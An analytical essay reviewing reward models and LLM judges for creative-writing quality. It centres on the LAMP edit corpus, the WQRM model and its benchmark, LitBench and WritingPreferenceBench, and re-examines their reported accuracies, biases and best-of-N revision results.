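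A model that points to individual flaws would be more informative than one that gives a single score, and LAMP's marked passages could help train it. Shaib and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this, using LAMP's non-fiction edits and their own annotations. About a third of the text it highlighted matched what copy-editors had highlighted, and it found less than a third of the copy-editors' highlights. It did better than GPT-5 with written instructions, but still poorly, so the edits do not readily yield a reliable detector of particular flaws.

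### Do the flaws of 2024 describe newer models?

LLMs have changed their style since they wrote the LAMP drafts. *The Economist* compared its articles with versions that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had written from summaries, covering 55,940 sentences. The 2026 study was republished in Hindustan Times as *How to spot AI writing*. The models no longer used "delve" and used "tapestries" less, but they favoured long Latinate words, nouns made from verbs, and long sentences with few commas. ChatGPT and Claude also used stock devices, such as "not X but Y" and lists of three, more often than human writers did.

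*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, found the same mixture of lost and surviving habits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often than human writers. But explanations of what things are not are 12 times as common in its writing as in human writing. Claude makes comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as human writers, and its score for mannered prose has risen by 19% since Claude Opus 4.

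These habits can change within months. In *The Economist*'s study, Claude was the only model that used more em dashes than people. By the end of September, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) described a version that had almost stopped using them. Its overall word choice was also closer to human writers' than its predecessor's was. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that appeared at least twice as often in that version's articles as in human ones on the same topics.

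Some of LAMP's categories fit these newer habits fairly well. Mannered prose seems close to purple prose, and a writer might mark an overlong sentence as poor structure or a pompous noun as awkward phrasing. "Not X but Y" has no category, although the habit already existed in 2024. One draft, shown in a screenshot of the LAMP editing tool, describes the pang a mother of young children feels when she sees a woman reading alone in a café: "It wasn't jealousy. It was the realization that" caring for her children had confined her too. A writer could cut this as exposition or a cliché, or leave it alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not count how often writers did either.

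A fixed penalty for the device would be a mistake. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint with early signs that LLMs overuse the device in some genres and underuse it in others. A reward model trained mainly on fiction would have trouble learning which genres it suits.

All these studies measure how AI writing differs from human writing, not how good it is. A phrase can be twice as common in AI text as in human text and still be harmless. The studies also deal mostly with articles. Graphite's prompt did not ask the models to avoid known AI habits, whereas the LAMP prompt told them to avoid clichés and ornament. The studies therefore cannot establish whether an MFA writer would make fewer edits to a 2026 draft than to one from 2024.

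WQRM's scores may not mean the same thing for newer models. The "cliché" category can cover phrases that become stale later, but WQRM learned from 1,000 pairs full of the clichés of 2024. ModernBERT's general knowledge of language may help it recognise new ones, though this needs testing. If a newer LLM has replaced the old stock phrases with new ones, its score could rise even though its prose is no fresher.

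New edits of 2026 drafts would update the training data, but only for habits that editors notice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people, recruited online, to edit LLM drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. By an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards each person's unaided writing but left them closer to LLM writing. Yet the participants thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did.

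One participant revised an apology letter heavily but kept the line "Our friendship means the world to me". Another cut a reference to someone "whose generosity knew no bounds", while others added clichés such as "She will forever be a part of our lives".

A similar problem could affect LAMP. If a writer overlooks a habit, it appears in both the draft and the edited version, so WQRM can't learn to penalise it from that pair. MFA writers paid to improve prose would probably miss less than the participants in Baumler and colleagues' study, who wanted to sound like themselves. The automatic measure may also detect traits that no reader minds. Even so, LAMP's edited paragraphs contain much of the LLM's wording.

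## How well do the scores agree with expert preferences?

WQRM agrees with 74.3% of the labels in the WQ benchmark, the highest accuracy of any model that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested in 2025. Experts supplied only 29% of those labels. Visitors to a website supplied 41%, and the remaining 30% are based on the assumption that famous authors write better than their imitators.

### Whose preferences the benchmark contains

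Each comparison has two texts for the same instruction and a label showing which is better. In four of the five datasets, every pair appears twice, once in each order, so the table also gives the number of distinct pairs.

| Dataset | Texts in a pair | Source of the label | Comparisons | Distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | A famous author's paragraph and an LLM's imitation | Assumed | 1,120 | 560 |
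| Style Mimic | A famous author's paragraph and an MFA student's imitation | Assumed | 300 | 150 |
| Art or Artifice | Two of four stories, one human and three by LLMs | Majority of three experts | 144 | 72 |
| LAMP test | Two of three versions: LLM draft, LLM edit, writer's edit | Majority of three professional writers | 1,206 | 603 |
| LM Arena | Two LLM answers | Public vote | 1,959 | 1,959 |

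Synthetic Mirror starts from 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction by authors such as Alice Munro, Jhumpa Lahiri and Annie Ernaux. An LLM extracted the plot and style of each paragraph, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote a version from that description. Nobody compared the versions with the originals, and the author's paragraph counts as better in all 560 pairs, as it does in Style Mimic. Chakrabarty and colleagues list experts as the annotators of both datasets, but their appendix describes the preference as implicit.

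The assumption that the human text is better is probably safe for Synthetic Mirror, where the LLMs worked from a prompt. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), LLMs and professionally trained writers emulated acclaimed authors, and expert readers strongly preferred the human writing to prompted LLM writing. Their preference reversed when the researchers fine-tuned the LLM (trained it further) on books. A future benchmark that includes writing from fine-tuned LLMs could often be wrong if it always labels the human text as better.

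*Art or Artifice* has 12 short stories from *The New Yorker*, each with versions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Each set of four makes six pairs, three of which include the human story. By this count, half the pairs are human-versus-AI, but Chakrabarty and colleagues give the share as 25%.

The researchers make the same mistake with the LAMP test, where they say that 33% of the pairs include the writer's edit. The correct share is two-thirds, because each of the 201 sets contains an LLM draft, a version edited by an LLM and a version edited by a writer. This share affects how well the test can distinguish judging quality from detecting AI text. The test's labels very probably come from the blind test described earlier, since the design and the number of rankings closely match.

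LM Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two LLMs. Chakrabarty and colleagues started with 100,000 creative-writing comparisons from the site and removed ties, non-English texts, and very short or very long answers. They then used GPT-4o to discard requests that weren't really for creative writing.

### What goes into the 74.3%

The next table compares the combined encoder version of WQRM with five models that were not trained on expert edits. OpenAI's o1 and o3 work through a problem in writing before they answer, while GPT-4o answers directly. Skywork-Reward is a general-purpose reward model. Pangram is a commercial AI-text detector, and the text it rates as more human counts as its choice.

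| Model | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP test | Style Mimic | LM Arena | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward | 90.3% | 68.1% | 54.2% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 67.4% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
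| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

The overall figure is the plain mean of the five datasets:

$$\frac{99.8+80.6+72.6+67.3+51.0}{5}=74.3$$

The average weights each dataset equally, so one of the 72 distinct pairs in Art or Artifice counts as much as 27 of the 1,959 in LM Arena. Other ways of averaging give quite different results.

| Method of averaging | WQRM | o3 | Pangram |
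|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the five datasets | 74.3% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| All 4,729 comparisons count equally | 70.0% | 58.2% | 63.4% |
| Each distinct pair counts once | 64.4% | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| Plain mean without Synthetic Mirror | 67.9% | 63.5% | 56.2% |
| Only pairs that experts judged | 73.5% | 46.1% | 58.2% |

WQRM comes first under every method. Its lead over o3 is 10.0 points with Synthetic Mirror included, 4.4 points without it, and 27 points on the pairs that experts judged.

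The last row best measures how well WQRM agrees with experts, though it mostly reflects familiar material. The LAMP test supplies 603 of the 675 distinct pairs. Its drafts resemble those in the training data, and its judges probably come from the same group of writers who edited them. Art or Artifice is the only unfamiliar dataset with expert judgments. WQRM's 80.6% on its 72 pairs has a margin of error of about nine points, even if the pairs are treated as independent, and o3's 85.4% is within that margin.

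No model could always agree with the experts, because the experts do not agree with each other. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on human agreement, including some for experts who applied pass-or-fail tests of craft to 48 stories, apparently the same ones as in *Art or Artifice*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.39 for structure, 0.27 for coherence and 0.39 for pacing. Ranking whole stories is a different task, and a majority of three experts is steadier than one, but 73.5% may still be closer to the practical limit than it looks. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not report how often one additional expert matches the majority, which would be a useful comparison.

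### Chance agreement with the public

WQRM scored 51.0% on LM Arena, which is indistinguishable from guessing because the margin of error on 1,959 pairs is about two points. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's votes may be broad and noisy. That can't fully explain the result, because o3 reached 59.6% on the same votes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a reward model that does better still. It writes a critique of both texts before choosing one. Such a model can choose correctly by luck even when its critique is poor, because there are only two possible answers. The researchers therefore used 12,000 human critiques to train a second model to identify the points a good critique should cover. During training, they rewarded the first model for covering those points as well as for choosing correctly. The best version, based on Google's Gemma 3 12B, scored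 65.2% on the LM Arena pairs, compared with 59.6% for Gemma before this training and between 52.8% and 59.2% for six openly available reward models.

The public votes therefore follow a pattern that WQRM has not learned. One likely reason is that WQRM isn't given the instruction, so it can't lower the score of a graceful, serious poem when the visitor asked for a funny one. Length may also contribute, since LM Arena answers can be several times longer than any LAMP paragraph.

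Public taste may also differ from expert taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, lay readers preferred the AI writing, but experts strongly preferred the human writing unless the LLM had been fine-tuned. A reward model trained on MFA writers' edits could therefore predict expert preferences well and public votes badly.

### Why the LLM judges of 2025 favoured machine prose

GPT-4o chose the famous author over the imitation in only 7.5% of the Synthetic Mirror comparisons. It had written half of the imitations and Claude the other half, but favouring its own work can't account for this result. Even if GPT-4o chose the author only in pairs with Claude's imitations, it would still have preferred Claude's version in 85% of those pairs. GPT-4o apparently favoured something that the prose of both models shared.

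Chakrabarty and colleagues describe an LLM judge comparing a paragraph by Ernaux with a machine version. Ernaux recalls a dinner in a mirrored restaurant in Tours and the resentment at being treated with contempt for not being chic. In the machine version, the narrator calls the dinner "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge praised that version for its emotional depth and found Ernaux's descriptions too literal. A LAMP writer would probably have cut the line as needless exposition, because the point is already clear from the scene.

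The LLM judges also did worse than chance on the LAMP test, where GPT-4o, o1 and o3 scored between 37.8% and 41.4%. Reversing GPT-4o's answers would have given 62.2%, so it could evidently tell the versions apart to some extent but tended to prefer the one the writers ranked lower. Adding five worked examples to GPT-4o's prompt raised its Synthetic Mirror score from 7.5% to 39.5% and its overall score from 40.9% to 54.3%. More examples brought no further gains.

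Newer models have since replaced the ones scored here. o3 chose the famous author 67.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for o1, which suggests that preferences were already changing. But the bias still appeared in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares human and AI drafts of scientific literature reviews using Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score. Experts ranked the human drafts first, while an LLM judge from the Qwen family gave them 310 on overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. This is strong evidence that the judge is biased towards AI text, though literature reviews have little in common with fiction.

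### Does WQRM judge quality or detect machine text?

Pangram has had no training on writing quality, yet its 65.0% overall is higher than the score of any LLM judge in the 2025 tests. The make-up of the benchmark explains this almost perfectly. Suppose that a detector always picks a human text over an AI one and guesses when it sees no such difference. It would score 100% on Synthetic Mirror. If the experts always preferred the human story in Art or Artifice, it would get that half of the pairs right and guess on the rest, for 75%. Counting all the LAMP versions as AI text, it would guess on the three remaining datasets:

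$$\frac{100+75+50+50+50}{5}=65.0$$

That is exactly Pangram's overall score, although its results on the individual datasets differ a little from this pattern.

WQRM could be doing something similar on part of the benchmark. Its 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror is very weak evidence that it can judge quality, since Pangram scored 100% there. The imitations were also similar to text WQRM was trained on. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all of them, as well as 72% of the drafts in the original LAMP corpus, which were mostly written from instructions based on *New Yorker* fiction.

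Detection could also explain much of the result on Art or Artifice. WQRM got 116 of the 144 comparisons right. At most 72 of those correct answers can involve the human story, which leaves at least 44 in the 72 comparisons between two LLM stories. Each pair appears twice, so this is equivalent to 22 of 36 distinct pairs, where random guessing would average 18. WQRM may have some ability to rank LLM stories, but this dataset is too small to show it.

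The LAMP test gives better evidence. WQRM scored 72.6% and Pangram 56.5%. All three versions in a set began as the same LLM draft and share much of its wording, so a tool that only separates human from AI text has little basis for ranking them. WQRM must be using information that Pangram doesn't.

That information could still be the traces of a human editor. Two-thirds of the LAMP pairs contain a version that a writer edited, and WQRM was trained to tell such versions from drafts. A simple rule could always rank the writer's edit first, the LLM's edit second and the untouched draft last, regardless of how well each one reads. The average ranks from the blind test imply that this rule would have matched 72% to 75% of the individual readers' judgments, and it would probably have matched the majority votes slightly more often. WQRM's 72.6% is no better than the rule's agreement.

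The comparison with Pangram shows that WQRM isn't merely an ordinary AI detector, but it can't show whether WQRM's scores reflect better prose or signs that a writer has edited the text. The two usually occur together in LAMP, since readers mostly preferred the writers' edits.

The 201 pairs of an LLM draft and an LLM edit would better test whether WQRM does more than detect AI writing, because no writer worked on either version, but Chakrabarty and colleagues do not report accuracy on those pairs separately. WQRM's 67.3% accuracy on Style Mimic is hard to explain by AI detection, because humans wrote both texts. The researchers' later study with nine writers is also relevant, because every text the writers ranked came from an LLM.

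Text from fine-tuned LLMs could provide an even harder test. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) used blind comparisons of excerpts up to 450 words long, about the length of a LAMP paragraph. Where experts prefer the AI excerpt, a reward model that measures quality should choose it too, while one that detects AI text should choose the human one.

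Newer LLM judges need the same scrutiny. According to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), current models can identify AI writing from a single text. An LLM judge could now score highly on Synthetic Mirror by recognising the imitation and choosing the human text.

### Reward models trained on Reddit votes

LitBench bases its preferences on Reddit upvotes, which are far cheaper to collect than expert edits. Fein and colleagues took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where users reply to prompts with stories. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. This produced 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Humans wrote all the stories, so detecting AI text should not help identify the better one.

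Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers tried to remove the most obvious distortions. They kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and required the upvotes in each pair to differ by at least 25%. The winning story also had to be the one posted later, so that it could not win just by being online longer. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

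Filtering the training pairs had a large effect. A small model trained on pairs selected without regard to posting times levelled off at about 65% accuracy on the test set. When the selection accounted for posting times but not length, the model levelled off at 70% and strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. The best models trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM judge without special training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later reported 79% with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model on a different set of held-out pairs.

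Fein and colleagues tested their best model on all five datasets. It scored high on Reddit stories but not on the WQ benchmark.

| Dataset | Reddit-trained model | WQRM |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 50.2% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | 47.2% | 80.6% |
| LAMP test | 47.8% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | 66.8% | 67.3% |
| LM Arena | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Plain mean | 53.1% | 74.3% |

The Reddit-trained model scores at or near chance on everything except Style Mimic. Its 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror shows that a model can learn what many readers like in human stories and still rate a famous author's writing above an LLM's imitation only about half the time. WQRM's near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror seems to depend on having LLM prose in its training data.

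The two models also learned to reward different qualities. Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or a clever joke. One winning story, limited to 50 words, describes a singer behind velvet curtains and the applause for her performance, then reveals that she is in the shower. A LAMP edit can improve such a story's sentences but rarely gives it a new ending. The strongest predictor of votes that the researchers found was narration that stays fixed on a first-person narrator's own perspective. Voters tended to dislike it, though literary fiction commonly uses it.

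The LitBench model's scores also only partly matched human preferences on new LLM stories. For 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues generated stories with two versions of GPT-4 and used their model to select the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Online participants preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time. This is a weak result because the best and worst of a large batch should be easier to tell apart than two random stories.

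### When both texts are competent AI prose

WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark from *Beyond Correctness*, contains 1,800 pairs of LLM-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Its creators removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths did not differ too much.

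The length matching seems fairly loose. Among the English pairs, the lengths of preferred texts vary about three times as much as those of rejected texts. Even so, the benchmark removes many easy clues, including the difference between human and AI prose.

The evidence that reasoning helps reward models in general is much weaker than the scores cited earlier suggest, which were 81.8% for models that write out their reasoning and an average of 52.7% for standard ones. The 81.8% is the English result of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. Two related models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and without the top model the reasoning group averages 58%. One standard model, RM-Mistral-7B, matched the second-best reasoning model in English at 62.6%. Two other standard models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

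Other tests give conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which uses expert-annotated stories, a reasoning reward model reached 68.3% and a standard one 54.1%. Standard models did better on the WQ benchmark and LitBench.

| Test | Standard reward model | Reasoning reward model | How the reasoning model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQ benchmark | 74.3% | 68.9% | Imitating Claude's rationales |
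| LitBench | 78% | 72% | Imitating GPT-4.1's rationales |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 62.6% | 81.8% | Includes reinforcement learning |
| Expert-annotated stories | 54.1% | 68.3% | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |

The table shows the best model of each type, and the last column suggests a possible explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own reasoning and is rewarded when its final choice is correct. In imitation, it learns to reproduce another model's explanation, whether or not that explanation helps it choose. Raychev and colleagues compared the two methods on a 4-billion-parameter model, using LitBench stories. Accuracy was 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitation and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The difference is large, although the labels in this comparison came from their 32-billion-parameter model rather than directly from readers.

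The training method explains only part of the gap between the largest reasoning model and the standard one. In *Rewarding Creativity*, reinforcement learning added only 4.9 to 6.3 points, so the reasoning model must already have been well ahead after imitation training alone.

Another difference is that WQRM and the LitBench models were trained on writing preferences, while the standard models tested on WritingPreferenceBench were general-purpose or, in AceMath's case, built for mathematics. Their 52.7% shows that ordinary reward models are poor judges of creative writing, which agrees with Skywork-Reward's weak results on much of the WQ benchmark. It doesn't show that a standard model trained on expert edits would fail. Nobody at either project tested WQRM on WritingPreferenceBench. That test would be especially useful because both texts in each pair are AI-written.

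Response length may also affect agreement. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on a wide range of preferences, found that a standard model scored 67.7% on writing tasks, while a leading generative model dropped to 62.4%. The writing responses were the longest in the test, and *RMGAP* suggests that variation in their phrasing and formatting interfered with the generative models' judgments. Li and colleagues also found no clear advantage for reasoning by itself. UltraRM-13B, a standard reward model, beat RM-R1-14B by 69.8% to 65.1% on LitBench and matched it on LM Arena. When they stopped rewarding their own model for good critiques, its LM Arena accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.1%, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter as well as its presence.

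### LLM judges in 2026

On WritingPreferenceBench, the LLM judges of 2025 averaged 53.9%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a sample of 263 pairs from that benchmark. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, Kimi-K2.6 55.9%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. The best result was 63.9%, from Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. With reasoning off, the same model scored 61.6%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about six points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

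The order of the texts strongly affected some of the judges. When the researchers swapped the two texts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed its verdict on 62% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. A judge that always picks the first text, for example, is right in one order and wrong in the other, so such a pair contributes 50% to its accuracy. If $a$ is DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, then

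$$0.62\times 0.5+0.38\times a=0.584$$

which gives an accuracy of about 72% on those pairs. The same calculation gives 57% for Kimi-K2.6, which was much more consistent but less often right. DeepSeek's low overall score thus comes largely from pairs where the order decided the answer. Asking it twice and keeping only the stable verdicts would make it considerably more reliable, at the cost of leaving most pairs undecided.

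## Does choosing revisions by the score give better prose?

A reward model can improve an LLM's writing without any change to the LLM. In best-of-N selection, the LLM writes N revisions of a draft, and the revision with the highest reward-model score is kept. This works only if at least one revision is good and the reward model ranks a good one first. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested automatic revision before WQRM existed, and their results show how good an LLM's edits are without selection.

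### A single automatic revision

The system that Chakrabarty and colleagues built for the LAMP paper edits a paragraph in two steps. First, an LLM given a few examples of writers' edits marks the weak passages and assigns each to one of the seven categories. Then it rewrites each passage, using a prompt with 25 examples of writers' rewrites for that category. Each model, including GPT-4o, edited its own drafts.

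The LLMs were fairly good at the first step. The overlap between the passages they marked and those a writer marked reached 0.46, compared with 0.57 between two writers. Giving them 25 examples instead of five did not help.

To find out which step held the system back, the researchers tested it in two ways. For 100 paragraphs the LLM did every step, including marking the passages to rewrite, and for another 100 it only rewrote passages that a writer had already marked. Twelve writers then ranked the results in the blind test described earlier, with three writers for each paragraph. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best.

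| Version | LLM marked the passages | Writer marked the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's edit | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| LLM's edit | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Unedited draft | 2.55 | 2.47 |

The order was the same in both cases, and the LLM's edit did no better when a writer chose the passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that rewriting is the bottleneck. Because the two columns come from different paragraphs, a small benefit from the writers' choices could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

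The ranks and the shares of first and last places also imply that the LLM's edit ranked above the draft in between roughly 66% and 75% of the rankings, and above the writer's edit in between 26% and 35%. So a single automatic revision usually improved the draft, but usually less than a professional's edit did.

The LLMs handled purple prose best, because fixing it mostly means simplifying. For example, "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" became "he remained confused". They were worst at adding detail. In one draft, a woman's irritation at a noise turns into calm. The writer added that the noise at least meant someone else was awake, while the LLM added a repetitive thumping that lulled her into "a trance-like state".

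### Twenty revisions and a choice

If rewriting is the weak step, an obvious remedy is to train the LLM to do it better. Another is to generate many rewrites and keep the best. For the WQRM study, Chakrabarty and colleagues did both:

1. GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B writes a first draft from an instruction.
2. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on LAMP, lists the weak spans in the draft.
3. The fine-tuned model writes a replacement for each span.
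4. It substitutes the replacements into the draft and leaves the remaining text alone.
5. The model repeats steps 2 to 4 until there are 20 candidate revisions.
6. WQRM scores the candidates and picks the highest.

The fine-tuning data consists of edit traces, which record a writer's work on a paragraph step by step. One published trace, of a draft about an ultrasound scan, marks the opening sentence about a dim room and the hum of machinery as awkward phrasing. In the replacement, the hum fills the room "with an unfamiliar yet gentle melody". The trace also marks a sentence about the technician as lacking detail, and the replacement adds that the patient is lying on a table and has a "rounded belly". Neither change is an obvious improvement, and the first arguably swaps plain wording for a cliché. A model trained on such traces will learn some poor edits as well as good ones, which is another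 reason to select among its outputs.

Some simple statistics show how much selection can achieve. Suppose that the scores of the 20 candidates are independent and follow a bell curve. The highest score will then be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, and quality among the candidates has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, the expected gain in quality is roughly

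$$\text{gain} \approx 1.87\,\rho\,\sigma_q$$

Choosing by the score doesn't help if the candidates are all equally good ($\sigma_q = 0$) or if the score is unrelated to quality. Generating more candidates has diminishing returns, since 100 candidates would raise the multiplier only to 2.51, and stronger selection increases the risk of over-optimisation.

### What the nine writers preferred

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the pipeline on 100 drafts, half by GPT-4o and half by Llama, written from 90 instructions for literary fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. An LLM derived the fiction and non-fiction instructions from published paragraphs and news articles. The marketing instructions were based on home, kitchen and technology products recommended by Wirecutter, a product-review site.

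The researchers compared three versions of each text: the first draft, a randomly chosen revision, and the revision with the highest WQRM score. Nine professional writers, recruited through MFA mailing lists, ranked the versions by overall quality. Three writers ranked each set, for 300 rankings in all.

| Text | Average rank | Gain over the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Best revision by score | 1.58 | 0.68 |
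| Random revision | 2.09 | 0.17 |
| First draft | 2.26 | – |

Choosing revisions by score accounted for three-quarters of the gain. On average, a random revision ranked 0.17 places above the draft, and the revision chosen by score ranked another 0.51 places higher. The average ranks add up to 5.93, whereas strict rankings of three texts would give 6, so the data may contain some ties, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the order.

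An LLM wrote all three texts, so a preference for human writing can't explain the result, though it could in much of the benchmark. The same fine-tuned model produced both the random revision and the best revision, so the difference between them comes from choosing by the score.

The study doesn't show whether WQRM selects revisions better than a simpler method would, because the researchers didn't test an LLM judge, or a rule such as picking the shortest, on the same 20 candidates. They also left out writer-edited versions, so the study doesn't show how close the best revision comes to a professional's edit.

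### The missing low scorers

Before choosing the texts, Chakrabarty and colleagues discarded every candidate that WQRM scored below the first draft. It makes sense for a practical system to do the same, since a user has no reason to accept a revision that scores lower than the original. But the filter affects how to interpret the experiment, because its comparisons include only revisions that scored at least as high as the first draft.

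The "random" revision had already passed one round of selection. If the filter removed the lower half of the candidates, for example, a random survivor would score about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean of all 20, and the top candidate's lead over it would shrink from 1.87 standard deviations to about 1.07. The study therefore probably overstates the quality of an ordinary revision and understates how much selection improves on it. The size of this bias depends on how many candidates the filter removed, which the researchers do not report.

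Because of the filter, the best revision also scores highest in every set, the random revision second and the draft last. When writers compared the draft with a revision, a rule that always favoured the edited text would therefore have matched their preferences exactly as often as WQRM did. Only the comparison between the two revisions tests whether the score can distinguish one edit from another.

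Chakrabarty and colleagues report that experts agreed with WQRM 66% of the time overall. They don't break this figure down by type of pair, but it can be estimated from the average ranks. A text's average rank is 1 plus the rates at which the other two texts beat it. Write $p_{BD}$ for how often writers preferred the best revision to the draft, $p_{BR}$ for the best over the random revision, and $p_{RD}$ for the random revision over the draft. If the 66% counts all the pairs that individual writers ranked, then

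$$\begin{aligned}
p_{BD}+p_{BR} &= 3-1.58 = 1.42\\
p_{BD}+p_{RD} &= 2.26-1 = 1.26\\
p_{BD}+p_{BR}+p_{RD} &= 3\times 0.66 = 1.98
\end{aligned}$$

By this calculation, writers preferred the best revision to the draft about 70% of the time, the best revision to the random one about 72% of the time, and the random revision to the draft about 56% of the time. Ties could shift these numbers by a few points. If the 66% refers to majority votes rather than individual choices, the 56% would be even lower, because the majority agreed with WQRM more often than individual writers did.

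The writers seem to have preferred the score's choice to another revision about seven times in ten, which is a useful margin. Without that choice, the pipeline barely improved the drafts. The earlier system, which was only prompted with examples, did better, with its revisions preferred to its drafts 66% to 75% of the time. The results are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different writers and the earlier one used mostly fiction. Still, there is no sign that fine-tuning on LAMP fixed the rewriting step, and most of the improvement seems to have come from selection.

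### What a reward gap is worth

When two revisions score 6.8 and 6.6, a user wants to know whether the difference matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore compared the reward gap in each pair with how often experts preferred the higher-scoring text.

| Reward gap | Agreement with WQRM |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 55% |
| All pairs | 66% |
| More than 1 | 72.2% |
| More than 3 | 80% |

The first and last rows show the agreement of individual writers. Agreement with the majority of three rose more steeply, as expected if a majority evens out some differences in taste.

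The researchers call WQRM well calibrated. Strictly, a calibrated model gives probabilities that match how often it is right, so predictions it gives an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. WQRM gives no probabilities, and the study shows only the weaker result that agreement increases with the score gap.

A WQRM point is also worth less than a point in the Bradley–Terry model, where a lead of three gives a 95% chance of being preferred. This is no fault, since WQRM's scale comes from writers' marks out of 10. A rough curve that fits the reported figures is

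$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4g}}$$

where $g$ is the reward gap. It gives 80% for a gap of 3.5, 72% for 2.4, and 60% for 1. For two revisions that score 6.8 and 6.6, it gives 52%, which is little better than tossing a coin.

In best-of-N selection, the top few of 20 candidates may well score within half a point of one another, so WQRM can be fairly good at avoiding weak revisions without reliably finding the best one. A person who reads the top three to choose one would probably lose little by ignoring their order.

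The filter also complicates the calibration result. In every set, the best revision has the highest score and the draft has the lowest, so the widest score gap is between the best revision and the draft. Much of the agreement at wide gaps therefore comes from writers preferring a revision to an unedited draft. Plotting the pairs of revisions separately would show whether a wide gap also predicts which of two revisions is better.

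### Fiction, marketing and the two drafting models

The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank for all three genres and both drafting models. The preference for it was stronger in fiction than in non-fiction, and stronger for GPT-4o's drafts than for Llama's.

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute both differences to WQRM's training data, which was mostly fiction and, by their account, contained no Llama drafts. The explanation for fiction is plausible, but the one for Llama is doubtful because the original LAMP corpus did include Llama drafts. Llama may also have been a weaker editor. Each model revised its own drafts, so the Llama sets differed from the GPT-4o sets in both the draft and all 20 revisions. If Llama's revisions were poorer or more alike, choosing among them would have helped less, even with a perfect score. Having each model revise the other's drafts would separate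 these explanations.

The result for marketing is encouraging, because LAMP contains no marketing copy. But professional writers ranked the texts for quality, and a company would also want to know whether the copy was accurate and sold the product. A revision could read better but leave out a feature that buyers care about.

### A father, a novel and a suitcase

In one published example, the experts ranked three versions of a story in the same order as WQRM. In the draft, the narrator, aged 22, gives a first novel to their father, who predicts literary greatness. The father dies in 2002 and leaves a suitcase, and years later the narrator wins a prize.

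| | First draft | Random revision | Best revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WQRM score | 3.30 | 4.43 | 6.84 |
| Length | 276 words | 246 words | 177 words |
| The embrace | "an embrace that spoke volumes" | "he embraced me" | "we embraced" |
| The death | "an inevitable yet profound shift" | Unchanged | "an unwelcome heaviness" |
| The ending | The father's belief "remains a compass" | The compass, then "I wish I could send him an update" | "I swear I can still hear him now" |

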